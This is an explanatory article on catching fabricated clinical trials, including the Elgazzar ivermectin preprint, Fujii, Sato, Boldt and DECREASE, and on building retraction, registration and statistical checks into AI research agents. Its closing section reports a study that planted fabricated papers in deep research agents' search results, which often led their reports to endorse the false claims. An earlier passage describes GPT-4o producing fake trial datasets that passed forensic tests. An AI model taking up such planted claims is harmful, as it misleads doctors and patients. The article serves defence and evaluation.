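In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce data for three fictional trials of eye treatments. In the first 12 datasets, 103 of 304 forensic tests (34%) found signs of fabrication. Some participants' details contradicted each other, and measurements that should have been related were not. The researchers then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions based on these failures. It produced 12 new datasets, in which 4.6% of tests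 found a problem, and four of those datasets passed as authentic.

The improved fakes raised 14 alarms, close to the 15 or so false alarms expected from 304 independent tests on genuine data at the usual 5% threshold. Eight of the 12 fakes still had suspicious features that a careful examiner would have had reason to question. One of the researchers, Matthias Wjst, had earlier argued in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, that producing a credible dataset was much harder than news reports suggested. The later results partly support him, since the model needed expert guidance. But the team ran the experiment in November 2024, and current models are much better at statistics and programming.

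Developers also have good reasons to make artificial patient data more realistic. Privacy rules often prevent researchers from sharing real patient records, so Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) compared tables generated by GPT-4o with real surgical records in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*. More realistic artificial data will probably help fabricators too.

Better forensic tests may detect some of these datasets, but no calculation can establish that the patients existed. To confirm that they did, someone has to contact the hospital or the ethics committee that approved the trial. Carlisle reports that the editors of Anaesthesia spent many hours trying to reach such bodies in other countries, without success.

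## Which checks would have caught the documented cases?

For a few suspect trials, investigators have learned enough to show which check could have raised concerns, and how early. The best documented case is ivermectin, a treatment for parasitic worms that many doctors gave to COVID-19 patients in 2020 and 2021. Four older cases involve anti-nausea drugs, treatments to prevent hip fractures, fluids for critically ill patients, and heart drugs given before surgery.

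### The Elgazzar preprint

On 13 November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five colleagues posted a paper on Research Square, a website for research that has not been peer reviewed. They described a 600-patient trial in which ivermectin greatly reduced deaths, shortened hospital stays and prevented infection. No journal published the paper, but about 30 studies cited it, according to Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington, 2022) gives the trial's relative risk of death as 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35), a 92% lower risk with ivermectin.

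Some readers were sceptical from the start. In January 2021, a briefing from South Africa's health department rated the trial at "high risk of bias" because the paper left out so much detail. The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz complained that the paper contradicted itself and did not explain how the researchers had assigned patients to groups. Meta-analyses included the trial despite these criticisms.

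### How the trial got into a meta-analysis

The most informative example is a 2021 ivermectin meta-analysis in the American Journal of Therapeutics, because its authors followed many of the standards an AI research agent might adopt. They wrote a protocol, had two people select the trials, assessed risk of bias with a Cochrane tool and rated certainty with GRADE. Across 15 trials with 2,438 participants, they found a relative risk of death of 0.38 (0.19 to 0.73). The Elgazzar trial accounted for 15.5% of the effect, according to a Nature news report quoted in EBGH's *Flawed ivermectin preprint highlights challenges of COVID drug studies* (2021).

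Risk-of-bias assessment did not help. The reviewers emailed Elgazzar's team, received data in reply, and judged the random sequence and its concealment satisfactory. When they left out trials at higher risk of bias, the relative risk fell to 0.29 (0.10 to 0.80), so the apparent benefit grew.

The reviewers rated the evidence on deaths as moderate certainty, taking off one level for weaknesses in the trials' design. I² was 49%, but the disagreement came mainly from a Brazilian trial at low risk of bias, whose result was less favourable than the others. Leaving it out would have changed the relative risk from 0.38 to 0.31. The reviewers kept it in their main analysis, but an automatic rule for removing outliers could have dropped it and kept Elgazzar's trial.

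The reviewers also ran a trial sequential analysis, which estimates how many participants a meta-analysis needs before its result is conclusive. They needed 1,810 and had 2,438, so they described the evidence of benefit as firm, but the calculation assumes that all the participants were real.

By a rough calculation, removing the worst trial, Elgazzar, would still have left an apparent halving of deaths. The other 14 trials would give a relative risk of about 0.51 if the 15.5% was Elgazzar's share of the weight, its relative risk was 0.08, and the other trials kept their relative weights. Meyerowitz-Katz reran two meta-analyses without the Elgazzar data and found a much smaller effect, with no discernible benefit in severe disease. The remaining benefit disappeared when he also removed a second, poor-quality trial.

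The evidence on prevention was even weaker. The same meta-analysis found that ivermectin reduced infections by 86%, based on three trials, including the prevention part of Elgazzar's study. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) later assessed four prevention trials using RoB 2 and, where possible, checked the raw data. They classed one as potentially fraudulent and two as high risk of bias, and had some concerns about the fourth.

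### What investigators found in the data

Jack Lawrence, a medical student who wrote for Grftr News, examined the paper and obtained a spreadsheet that its authors had described as their original data. He asked Nick Brown, who co-invented GRIM, to analyse it. Kyle Sheldrick, a doctor in Sydney, was already looking at the paper independently.

Anyone could have found three of the warning signs without the spreadsheet:

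- The researchers registered the trial only after they had finished it and posted their first draft. Meyerowitz-Katz pointed out that late registration is common and does not prove misconduct.
- They had copied nearly all of the introduction from other sources, sometimes swapping in synonyms. "Severe acute respiratory syndrome", part of the full name of the virus, had become "extreme intense respiratory syndrome".
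- Some standard deviations were impossible given the ranges in the same table. In a large group, the standard deviation cannot be much more than half the distance between the lowest and highest values. If the youngest patient is 20 and the oldest is 60, for example, it cannot be 30.

The spreadsheet contained much stronger evidence:

- Many patients were near-copies of each other. Four men, with the initials NME, NEM, NES and NES, were all 51, had diarrhoea and the same haemoglobin level, received their diagnosis on 22 May 2020 and died on 29 May. Several patients shared the misspelling "coguh". Duplicates made up about half of the recorded deaths.
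- The deaths didn't match the paper. The authors had reported four deaths among 100 patients with mild or moderate disease on standard treatment, but the spreadsheet had none. For severe disease treated with ivermectin, they had reported two deaths and the spreadsheet had four.
- Almost half of the patients who died had done so before 8 June 2020, when the trial supposedly began. About a quarter of all the patients seem to have entered hospital before that date, according to The Medical Republic's *The watchdogs were asleep on the job*.
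- Every patient with severe disease on standard treatment was in intensive care, while those on ivermectin were in a mixture of intensive care and ordinary wards. Random allocation would be very unlikely to produce this.
- Of at least 250 results for ferritin, a protein in the blood, only two or three ended in the digit 3. If all ten digits were equally likely, three or fewer would occur about once in 70 million such sets.

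Research Square withdrew the paper on 14 July 2021, eight months after it first appeared. A revision dated 28 December 2020 had linked to the data, so reviewers had more than six months to look for these problems.

Brown concluded that the file could not be a true record of 600 patients, and Sheldrick called it fraud if it was the data behind the paper. But Grftr News accepted that a series of mistakes with training or test data was still possible, and Elgazzar's team had not answered its questions. Hill and colleagues use the term "potentially fraudulent". The investigators showed that nobody should rely on the trial, but they did not establish who invented the records or why.

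### Corrections after the withdrawal

In early July 2021, an agent that searched for retractions would have found no notice for the Elgazzar paper. From 14 July, it should have found the withdrawal, but human reviewers were slow to notice it. *Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19* (Cruciani et al., 2021), submitted to a journal in August, included the trial in its meta-analysis. A later *Correction* explained that Cruciani and colleagues had not known about the withdrawal. Checking each trial's status on the day of submission would have prevented the mistake.

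Cruciani and colleagues' result for severe disease was significant only with the trial included. With it, ivermectin reduced deaths by 17 percentage points (confidence interval 10 to 24). Without it, the reduction was 14 points, and the interval ran from 30 points fewer deaths to two points more. Their GRADE rating for this evidence was low certainty, after they took off two levels for selection bias, and that gave readers some protection. Readers of the review in the American Journal of Therapeutics had less, because the reviewers rated their evidence on deaths as moderate.

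Another group, Hill and colleagues, acted faster. By 10 August, a journal had announced that they would retract their meta-analysis and submit a new one without the withdrawn trial, according to Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021). The new version gave a relative risk of death of 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42). Its main analysis left out every trial at high risk of bias as well as Elgazzar's, so the result does not show the effect of removing that trial alone.

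In their later paper, Hill and colleagues divided the trials by quality, using Cochrane's risk-of-bias criteria and analysing raw data where they could. The trials at low risk of bias gave a relative risk of death of 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66). The risk-of-bias ratings separated stronger evidence from weaker only after Hill and colleagues had put the suspect trial in its own category. In the American Journal of Therapeutics, reviewers had accepted the description of the trial's methods, so restricting the analysis to better-rated trials made the problem worse.

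A recalculation can also mislead if the reviewers change something else at the same time. Pierre Kory, a prominent supporter of ivermectin, had written another review that included the Elgazzar trial. His group later published a letter reporting that removing the trial had hardly affected their results. But *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* found that the group had also added data from three more studies and dropped another one, without telling readers. An agent that reruns an analysis without a suspect trial should leave everything else unchanged.

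In February 2022, seven months after the withdrawal, the American Journal of Therapeutics published expressions of concern on two of its ivermectin meta-analyses, including Kory's (Retraction Watch, *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern*, 2022). Until then, a check of either review's own status would have found no warning.

BBC News reported that the data from a Lebanese ivermectin trial, like Elgazzar's, contained copied patients, with one block of 11 pasted in repeatedly. The authors withdrew the paper. Their leader, Ali Samaha, said someone had analysed a file meant for training a research assistant, according to Newshub's *Another study backing ivermectin as treatment for COVID-19 pulled after serious error* (2021). The authors still believed their conclusions. If the explanation is true, this was an honest error rather than fabrication, but reviewers would have had to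 exclude the published numbers either way.

### Should reviewers demand participant data?

In a 2021 letter in Nature Medicine, Lawrence, Meyerowitz-Katz, Brown, Sheldrick and James Heathers, the other inventor of GRIM, argued that a meta-analysis based only on published summaries is unreliable because its authors cannot see the problems that participant data would reveal. According to Scimex, a science news service, they proposed that reviewers include only studies whose individual participant data they can access. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*, a 2026 paper, adds that the danger is greatest when the public badly wants an answer and the available studies vary in reliability.

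Their proposal fits the ivermectin evidence well. The copied patients in both withdrawn trials were obvious in the spreadsheets, and in the Lebanese case they seem to have been the decisive evidence. But access to the data would not have been enough unless someone also checked it for repeated patients. Elgazzar's team had linked to their data and had answered reviewers' emails with data, so their trial might have met the requirement.

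The rule would also exclude most of the evidence on most questions. Very few of the manuscripts submitted to Anaesthesia mentioned publicly available data, so an agent that could not wait for authors to reply would have almost nothing to pool. A 2022 reply to the letter, also in Nature Medicine, defends the usual approach in its title, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence*.

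Requiring data for every trial is therefore too strict for general use, but an agent can at least open any dataset a paper links to. A simple search for nearly identical rows in the Elgazzar trial's data would have given reason for suspicion in December 2020.

### Cochrane's Research Integrity Assessment

Cochrane reviewers took a different approach, which did not need participant data. Before updating their 2021 review of ivermectin for COVID-19, they wrote a screening tool called the Research Integrity Assessment. *Identifying and managing problematic trials*, by Weibel, Popp and colleagues, describes the tool in detail.

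Two reviewers work through the tool's six domains in order. After each one, they can move on to the next, exclude the trial, or place it in "awaiting classification" and write to its authors. The first three domains mostly involve facts reviewers can look up. Weibel and colleagues recommend more caution with the other three, where judgements are subjective, and would give a trial the benefit of the doubt if it raised only one concern.

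The reviewers applied the tool to 25 trials:

| Domain | Main reason to exclude a trial | Trials assessed | Excluded | Trials with unanswered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retraction | A journal has retracted it | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Registration | Researchers did not register it before the first participant joined | 24 | 9 | 0 |
| 3. Ethics | It lacks ethics approval or written consent | 15 | 0 | 1 |
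| 4. Authors | The authors or locations do not fit the trial described | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 5. Methods | Chance did not decide the groups | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Results | There is clear evidence that the results are implausible | 14 | 0 | 3 |

The reviewers excluded 11 trials (44%), accepted 11 and left three awaiting classification. The last column adds up to more than three because the same trial could raise questions in several domains.

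Nine of the 11 excluded trials failed on registration. Researchers had never registered four of them and had registered the other five too late. No trial failed because of implausible results, but this doesn't mean that all 25 had plausible ones, because the nine that failed on registration never reached the sixth domain, which assesses plausibility.

Cochrane's reviewers had written their question carefully enough to exclude the treatment results of the most notorious trial, Elgazzar, before anyone used the tool to assess its integrity. The trial's comparison group had received hydroxychloroquine, and the reviewers had decided to exclude comparisons with drugs that do not work against COVID-19. Weibel and colleagues note that most of the retracted ivermectin trials did not meet the review's ordinary inclusion criteria. If the Elgazzar trial had been eligible, its late registration would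 have excluded it at the tool's second domain.

A check for advance registration is easy to automate and would remove many bad trials. In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues found that researchers had registered only 18.7% of the 1,330 retracted trials. But many sound trials would fail too. In the earlier exercise on 50 Cochrane reviews, 56% of ordinary trials failed or possibly failed this check. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes trials registered late and the trials come from different periods.

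Weibel and colleagues acknowledge they have no empirical evidence that registered trials can be trusted. They also warn that on some questions, researchers ran most of the trials before registries existed. Pandemic trials were all recent, so the rule was fairer for ivermectin than it would be for a drug tested mainly in the 1980s.

### Did the screening change the answer?

The 2022 update of Cochrane's *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19* dropped seven of the original review's 14 trials and added four. Six of the seven had not been registered in advance, and the other was not randomised. The 11 trials in the update had 3,409 participants.

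For patients in hospital, the relative risk of death with ivermectin was 0.60 (0.14 to 2.51), based on only 230 people, and the reviewers rated the evidence very low certainty. For patients treated at home, it was 0.77 (0.47 to 1.25), based on 2,860 people. The reviewers rated this evidence moderate certainty and concluded that ivermectin probably makes little or no difference to deaths.

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* probably gives the screening too much credit for materially changing the review's results and conclusions. The 2021 version had already found the evidence too weak to tell whether ivermectin worked, and Cochrane attributes the greater certainty in the update to better trials with more participants. Because the reviewers removed old trials and added new ones in the same update, the final results can't show the effect of the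 screening alone.

Later evidence supports Cochrane's conclusion. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a March 2026 meta-analysis of 40 trials, found no significant effect on deaths. Without the trials at high risk of bias, the relative risk was 0.93 (0.74 to 1.18). The 0.38 reported in 2021 is well below that interval.

Fabrication may not explain every favourable trial. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* pooled 12 trials with 3,901 patients, excluding trials suspected of fraud. Ivermectin's apparent effect on deaths depended on how common a parasitic worm called Strongyloides was in the region, with no sign of benefit where the worm was rare. Steroids, a standard treatment for severe COVID-19, can make this infection deadly, and ivermectin kills the worm. A trial with genuine data from an affected region could therefore find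 fewer deaths with ivermectin even if the drug did nothing to the virus. This explanation is tentative because the number of deaths was small, but it is a reason not to exclude a trial just because its result looks too good.

These checks don't cover one other warning sign. Ivermectin stopped the virus from multiplying in laboratory cells, but perhaps only at concentrations higher than patients could reach with normal doses. *Translational stewardship* argues that reviewers should examine favourable trials more closely when a treatment has this kind of problem. An agent that knew about this problem would have had reason to doubt a 92% reduction in deaths before looking at any patient records.

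### Fujii and Sato

In two of the older cases, an official inquiry found fabrication or the researcher admitted misconduct.

Yoshitaka Fujii published a long series of trials of drugs that prevent nausea and vomiting after surgery, especially granisetron. In 2000, Kranke, Apfel and Roewer published a letter titled *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting by Fujii et al. are incredibly nice!* They pointed out that his treatment groups often had the same number of patients with headaches, which would rarely happen so often by chance.

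A simple statistical check flagged Fujii's data in 2000, but journals did not act on it, and he continued publishing for more than a decade. In 2012, Carlisle analysed 168 of his trials and found patterns that random allocation could not plausibly explain. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists investigated and concluded that 172 of his papers contained fabricated data.

Yoshihiro Sato, a Japanese neurologist, ran trials of treatments to prevent hip fractures in older people, many of whom had Parkinson's disease or a previous stroke. In *Systematic review and statistical analysis of the integrity of 33 randomized controlled trials* (2016), Bolland, Avenell and colleagues examined his group's trials together and found a pooled relative risk of hip fracture of 0.22 (0.15 to 0.31). The relative risks in individual trials ranged from 0.10 to 0.33 regardless of treatment, and the benefits were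 much larger than in other researchers' trials.

It was also implausible that the research group had recruited large numbers of frail patients in very short periods and that few of them had died or dropped out. The treatment groups were far too similar before treatment. If chance alone had produced them, the probability of such an uneven spread of p-values would have been about 5 in 10⁸².

JAMA published one of Sato's trials in 2005 and retracted it in 2016, after he acknowledged misconduct. Weibel and colleagues recount that Avenell and colleagues later examined reviews and guidelines that cited his retracted trials, and concluded that many would probably change their findings without those trials.

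A reviewer with only one of Sato's papers might have noticed the small number of deaths or the large benefit, but the statistical evidence was much stronger with all 33. An agent that finds several trials by the same team should therefore examine them as a group, even if only one answers the user's question.

### Boldt and the DECREASE trials

In the other two cases, investigators found serious misconduct or poor practice in a researcher's work, but not necessarily in the trials that reviewers had pooled.

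Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, studied hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors gave through a drip to raise blood volume. Readers of a trial he published in 2009 noticed that the measurements varied implausibly little between patients. The journal retracted it in 2010, and other journals soon retracted dozens more of his papers, mostly because he had no ethics approval.

*Association of Hydroxyethyl Starch Administration With Mortality and Acute Kidney Injury in Critically Ill Patients Requiring Volume Resuscitation* (Zarychanski et al., 2013) then reviewed 38 trials of starch in critically ill patients, seven of them Boldt's. Excluding his trials raised the estimated relative risk of death from 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) to 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17), which made the increase in deaths statistically significant.

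The change was small, since the seven trials had only 590 of the 10,880 patients, but it affected how clearly the review could warn doctors about the harm. The seven predated the trials that journals had retracted by then, so a search for retractions would have missed them. Zarychanski and colleagues removed them because of what investigators had found in the same researcher's later work. INSPECT-SR has a check for this, although it gives grounds for suspicion and does not prove that the earlier trials were false.

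The DECREASE trials, led by Don Poldermans at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, tested heart treatments in patients having surgery. DECREASE I, published in 1999, gave some of its 112 patients bisoprolol, a beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart). Among patients on standard care, 34% had a heart attack or died of heart problems, compared with 3% of those on bisoprolol. European guidelines recommended beta-blockers partly because of this research, and Poldermans chaired the committee that wrote them.

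The university dismissed Poldermans in 2011 after an inquiry into his research. A later committee found serious faults in DECREASE IV, another beta-blocker trial, but did not investigate DECREASE I. Poldermans denied deliberate fraud.

*Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade to prevent perioperative death in non-cardiac surgery* (Bouri and colleagues, 2014) left out the two doubtful DECREASE trials. In the remaining nine trials, starting a beta-blocker before surgery increased deaths, with a relative risk of 1.27 (1.01 to 1.60). The DECREASE trials together gave a relative risk of 0.42 (0.15 to 1.22). Combining the two results with fixed-effect weights gives 1.21 (0.96 to 1.51), so including the DECREASE trials would have made a significant increase in deaths look uncertain. One large trial dominated the result from the nine. It used a high dose of a different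 beta-blocker and started it just before surgery, so the size of the harm may not apply to other ways of giving these drugs.

In both cases, the suspect trials obscured a treatment's harm. An agent that screened only trials with surprisingly good results might have caught DECREASE I but could easily have missed Boldt's trials, whose results differed little from those of the other trials.

### The cases against five checks

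The next table shows how each check would have performed given what reviewers could have known at the time. "Caught" means the check could have raised an alarm before the trial or its author was publicly exposed. "Caught late" means it would have worked only after that exposure, or after the trial had influenced other research for years. Many of these verdicts are judgements, since nobody has run all five checks on all the trials without knowing the outcome.

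| Case | Risk of bias | GRADE | Retraction status at the time | Trustworthiness screening | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgazzar (ivermectin) | Caught by South African officials, but missed by reviewers who accepted its randomisation | Missed: one review still rated the evidence moderate | Caught late: withdrawn after eight months | Caught: late registration and copied text | Caught: impossible standard deviations |
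| Fujii (nausea) | Missed: he described well-designed, blinded trials | Missed: his many trials supported each other | Caught late: most retractions followed the 2012 inquiry | Caught: implausibly regular results | Caught: matching headache counts, in 2000 |
| Sato (hip fractures) | Missed: reports of blinded trials could earn good ratings | Missed: his trials agreed with each other | Caught late: JAMA took 11 years | Caught: fast recruitment and few deaths | Caught late: strongest with all 33 trials, in 2016 |
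| Boldt (starch) | Missed: most other trials in the review also had unclear or high risk | Missed: I² was 0% | Missed: the seven trials had no retractions in 2013 | Caught late: retractions of his other work | Caught late: the odd measurements were in a different trial |
| DECREASE (beta-blockers) | Missed: lack of blinding matters little for deaths | Caught late: they conflicted with a large trial from 2008 | Missed: neither trial had a retraction when Bouri excluded it | Caught: an implausibly large benefit in DECREASE I | Missed: the known faults were in the records, not the published tables |

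Trustworthiness screening does best in the table, and checking for retractions never gives an early warning. GRADE partly succeeds in only one case, the DECREASE trials. Their conflict with a larger trial would have lowered the certainty rating, but a reviewer could not have used GRADE to decide whether to believe them or the larger trial.

The table makes screening look better than it probably is, because several people who exposed these trials later helped to write the tools. The INSPECT-SR team, listed by Wilkinson and colleagues, includes four of the five people who wrote the Nature Medicine letter on ivermectin, two developers of the Research Integrity Assessment, and Avenell and Andrew Grey, who investigated Sato's trials. Unsurprisingly, the tools check for late registration, implausible recruitment and copied text. Similarly, the Cochrane team wrote its assessment after ivermectin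 trials had begun to lose credibility, and tested it on the same group of trials.

Reviewers also spot an implausible result more easily once they know the trial is suspect. DECREASE I appeared in a leading journal, and many experts read it without objecting. A reviewer using INSPECT-SR in 1999 might also have accepted the large benefit it reported, so the "caught" in that row may overstate what the check would have done.

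The table can include only trials that somebody exposed. Investigators found several of them through odd numbers or copied data, so checks for those faults are bound to do well. If a fabricated trial passed all five checks and nobody who worked on it spoke up, reviewers would still be pooling it.

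## How would the checks be built into a research agent and tested?

No single check caught every documented case, so an agent needs several in a sensible order. In *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, Moses Mo and colleagues propose such an order for systematic reviews. Their framework sorts warning signs into layers. The article layer covers odd text, images and statistics. The trial layer covers mismatches with the trial registry and implausible data. The network layer covers the track record of authors, institutions and journals.

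Software checks for retractions, missing registrations and duplicate papers as soon as a search finds a trial, and later compares the registered plan with the published report. Reviewers then apply INSPECT-SR mainly to flagged trials, and people make the final decisions on which trials to include. In July 2026, Mo and colleagues wrote that no widely adopted system combined these steps.

### A procedure in ten steps

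This table adapts the framework to an AI research agent, which has to produce an answer as well as a list of acceptable trials.

| Step | Kind of work | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match each source to one study | Database query, then a model's judgement on whether the source supports the claim | Doubtful matches |
| 2. Look up retractions and other notices | Database query | What an ambiguous notice means |
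| 3. Compare the registry entry with the paper | Query for the entry, calculation for dates, model's judgement for outcomes | Whether a discrepancy has an innocent explanation |
| 4. Test the numbers | Calculation, using figures that a model extracts | Whether a failed test could be a typing error |
| 5. Screen for trustworthiness | Model's judgement | Whether to exclude the trial |
| 6. Rate risk of bias | Model's judgement for the questions, calculation for the rating | Whether to override the rating |
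| 7. Pool with and without doubtful trials | Calculation | Whether the trials are similar enough to pool |
| 8. Grade certainty | Calculation for I² and the interval, model's judgement for the rest | The final rating |
| 9. Record the reasons | Automatic log | Nothing |
| 10. Recheck stored answers when a notice appears | Database query, then steps 7 and 8 again | Whether the change affects a patient's care |

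The procedure departs from the framework in several places. Mo and colleagues list Statcheck and GRIM among the tools for the first screening, but elsewhere they reserve statistical forensics for trials that still look doubtful after INSPECT-SR. An agent should run these tools on every trial, because they take little compute and a fake trial may raise no other flag. Since a fake can go unflagged, the agent should also apply INSPECT-SR to every trial that could change the answer.

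When the agent checks a trial's authors, it looks only for specific notices about their other studies. It doesn't give the trial a risk score based on their institution or country. Mo and colleagues include institutional scores but warn that these are especially prone to unfair attribution and could disadvantage researchers in poorer countries.

Finally, the framework relies on a reviewer to decide, but a doctor who wants an answer in half an hour may have nobody to ask. The agent can then report the result with and without the doubtful trial and explain why that trial is in doubt.

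### One question from search to answer

Suppose a doctor had asked such an agent on 1 July 2021 whether ivermectin reduces deaths from COVID-19, and the agent had found the 15 trials in the American Journal of Therapeutics meta-analysis. One of them was reported in Elgazzar's preprint, which Research Square withdrew two weeks later.

The agent first matches each source to a study. Elgazzar's team posted more than one version of the preprint, and several reviews include the trial, so the agent has to recognise the same trial in all of them and count its patients once. It must also check that each identifier leads to the right paper. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked 4,863 citations from three open-weight models that used search tools to answer unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of the citations led nowhere, but 15.9% of the real ones led to a paper that didn't support the claim. One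 model gave a roughly correct efficacy figure for an mRNA vaccine but attached the identifier of an eye study.

The 15.9% is a language model's estimate. A second model estimated 10.6%, and non-experts who checked a sample flagged even fewer citations. The rate ranged from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, though the GLM-5.1 figure comes from only 97 citations. Web addresses seem less reliable than database identifiers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated addresses at 3% to 13%.

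Human reviewers can fail at this step too. In September 2026, a journal retracted a systematic review of small language models in healthcare because 25 of its 35 included studies matched no identifiable source, according to the notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026). The review's tables labelled those 25 "[Placeholder]". Software that required a working identifier for every study would have caught the missing sources.

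At the second step, the agent finds no notice for Elgazzar. It should store that result with the date, and it must not record a failed lookup as one that found no notice. Jeong's first count of fabricated citations was more than ten times too high because the program recorded temporary refusals by the database as missing papers. With retractions, it is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and treat a refused query as proof that a paper has no notice.

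Ordinary software should run these lookups every time, without waiting for the model to request them. On one of Jeong's harder sets of questions, two of the three models answered more than 60% of the time without using any tool.

The third step shows that Elgazzar's team registered the trial only after finishing it. When researchers registered a trial on time, the agent can also compare the planned outcomes with the published ones. Mo and colleagues report that the COMPare project did this by hand for 67 trials in leading journals and found an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

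At the fourth step, the agent runs the calculations and finds impossible standard deviations in the paper and near-identical patient records in the linked spreadsheet. The agent should record where it found each number so that a person can check it, because one misread digit can make a genuine average look impossible.

A model applying INSPECT-SR now has good grounds for a judgement of "serious concerns". If a person is available, they confirm the judgement and exclude the trial. Otherwise, the agent marks the trial as doubtful and continues with two versions of the evidence, one with the trial and one without it.

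The agent then rates risk of bias. ROBOTO2, software by Chintalapati and colleagues, is a useful example for this step. It finds the relevant paragraphs for each RoB 2 question, a language model answers from them, and code applies the published rules. An expert can change any answer, and the software keeps both versions. The best model scored 0.71 out of 1 with the full article and 0.65 with three selected paragraphs, so an agent should use the full text where possible.

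At the seventh step, a statistical program pools the trials' data on deaths. Removing the Elgazzar trial moves the relative risk from 0.38 to about 0.51. If the other trials vary as much as before, the confidence interval now runs from roughly 0.24 to 1.05, so the result is no longer statistically significant.

The original reviewers rated this evidence moderate certainty. The wider interval would lower that rating another level for imprecision and change the wording from "probably reduces deaths" to "may reduce deaths". That is still too favourable, given what later trials found, because several of the remaining trials were also poor. But the doctor would have had a more cautious answer than the published meta-analysis gave, and would have known how much the firmer result depended on one suspect trial.

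The agent then records its reasons. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that each key claim should link to the specific evidence for and against it, and that a log of the agent's actions is not enough. Here, the record would link the phrase "may reduce deaths" to both pooled results, and the doubt about Elgazzar to the late registration, the impossible numbers and the copied patient records.

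Research Square withdraws the preprint on 14 July. Once a database lists the withdrawal, software that compares new notices with stored answers finds the answer to the doctor's question, removes the 0.38 from it and sends the doctor an update. Cruciani's team had no such alert when they submitted their review in August with the trial still included.

### What the review organisations require

Organisations that publish systematic reviews already have rules for authors who use AI. The rules draw on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), an international set of recommendations for reviewers, tool developers and publishers. Cochrane, which co-leads the project, says the three RAISE papers cover good practice, how to build and evaluate AI tools, and how to choose them.

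Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, set out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of their review. They remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI's work. Whenever AI makes or suggests a judgement, including a risk-of-bias or GRADE rating, authors must report:

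- the tool, its version and the date they used it;
- what they used it for;
- the evidence that it works well enough for that purpose;
- its limitations, and any interest they have in it.

The four organisations also call on developers to publish how their tools work, how they were tested and where they perform badly. But they think AI could reduce risk too. Flemyng and colleagues note that a person screening abstracts alone wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies, and suggest using AI as a second reader.

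Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarises the April 2026 version of RAISE in more detail. Nested Knowledge sells review software and stresses that this is its own interpretation. By its reading, AI searches should only supplement a traditional search, and a model's risk-of-bias ratings should supplement a person's. Language models should not combine results across studies themselves, but they may write code for a statistical program if reviewers document it and know enough to check it.

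Under these rules, the seventh step is acceptable because a program does the arithmetic. For the steps that depend on a model's judgement, either a person would need to check the work or there would need to be evidence from the same review that the model is good enough. A typical deep research agent would break the guidance both by searching alone and by writing a conclusion across studies. However, the joint position applies to people who write reviews for the four organisations, not to companies that sell agents or doctors who use them.

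### What current products offer

Nested Knowledge's guide describes a feature that uses a language model to fill in existing risk-of-bias tools. Experts must either check every answer or establish during the review that the model is accurate enough. A rule-based program does the meta-analysis. The guide describes no feature for finding retractions or screening for trustworthiness. Cochrane chose Nested Knowledge and Laser AI from 48 submissions for a pilot with its review teams, but says this is not an endorsement.

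Other tools each cover a single step. ROBOTO2 handles risk of bias, and INSPECT-AI covers four of INSPECT-SR's 21 checks. A reviewer who used all three products would still have to do most of the trustworthiness screening by hand.

Doctors are more likely to use a search product such as OpenEvidence, which is only for health professionals. When Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July 2025 version, it gave good overviews of topics but was poor at identifying retracted articles. It covered only some of their 15 test papers. Newer versions may be better.

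### What the checks would cost

The database queries cost almost nothing because the Retraction Watch data are free. The best published guide to the cost of the model's work is INSPECT-AI's figure of two to ten cents per paper.

INSPECT-SR and RoB 2 together have 43 checks and questions. If an agent reread a trial's paper for each one, at two to ten cents per reading, checking the 15 ivermectin trials would cost about $13 to $65. Answering several questions per reading would cost less, while using a stronger model could cost many times more. The estimate excludes searching and writing.

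People's time costs far more. Two people working at the median speed of INSPECT-SR's testers would need 22.5 hours to screen the 15 trials, and rating risk of bias at the speed of Huang's human reviewers would take another eight hours. If they screened only four trials the agent had flagged, the screening would take six hours. That saving depends on the agent flagging the right trials, so its flagging needs to be tested first.

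### Planting false papers

One way to test an agent is to add a false document to its search results and check whether its report endorses the claim. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* did this with two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers wrote a false conclusion and generated documents to support it, styled as papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. A report failed only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

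No report failed without planted documents. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports failed, and five documents raised this only to 58.3%. A single fabricated paper can therefore be enough to make a report fail, even if the agent has plenty of other sources.

Agents were more likely to adopt a claim from a document that looked like a research paper (61.0%) than from a social media post (37.5%). This preference is usually sensible, but it helps someone who fabricates a trial. Timing had a larger effect, with agents adopting 40.5% of the false conclusions when the document was there from the start and 85.5% when it arrived just before the final writing. An agent should therefore put late additions through the same checks as everything else and repeat the lookups before it writes.

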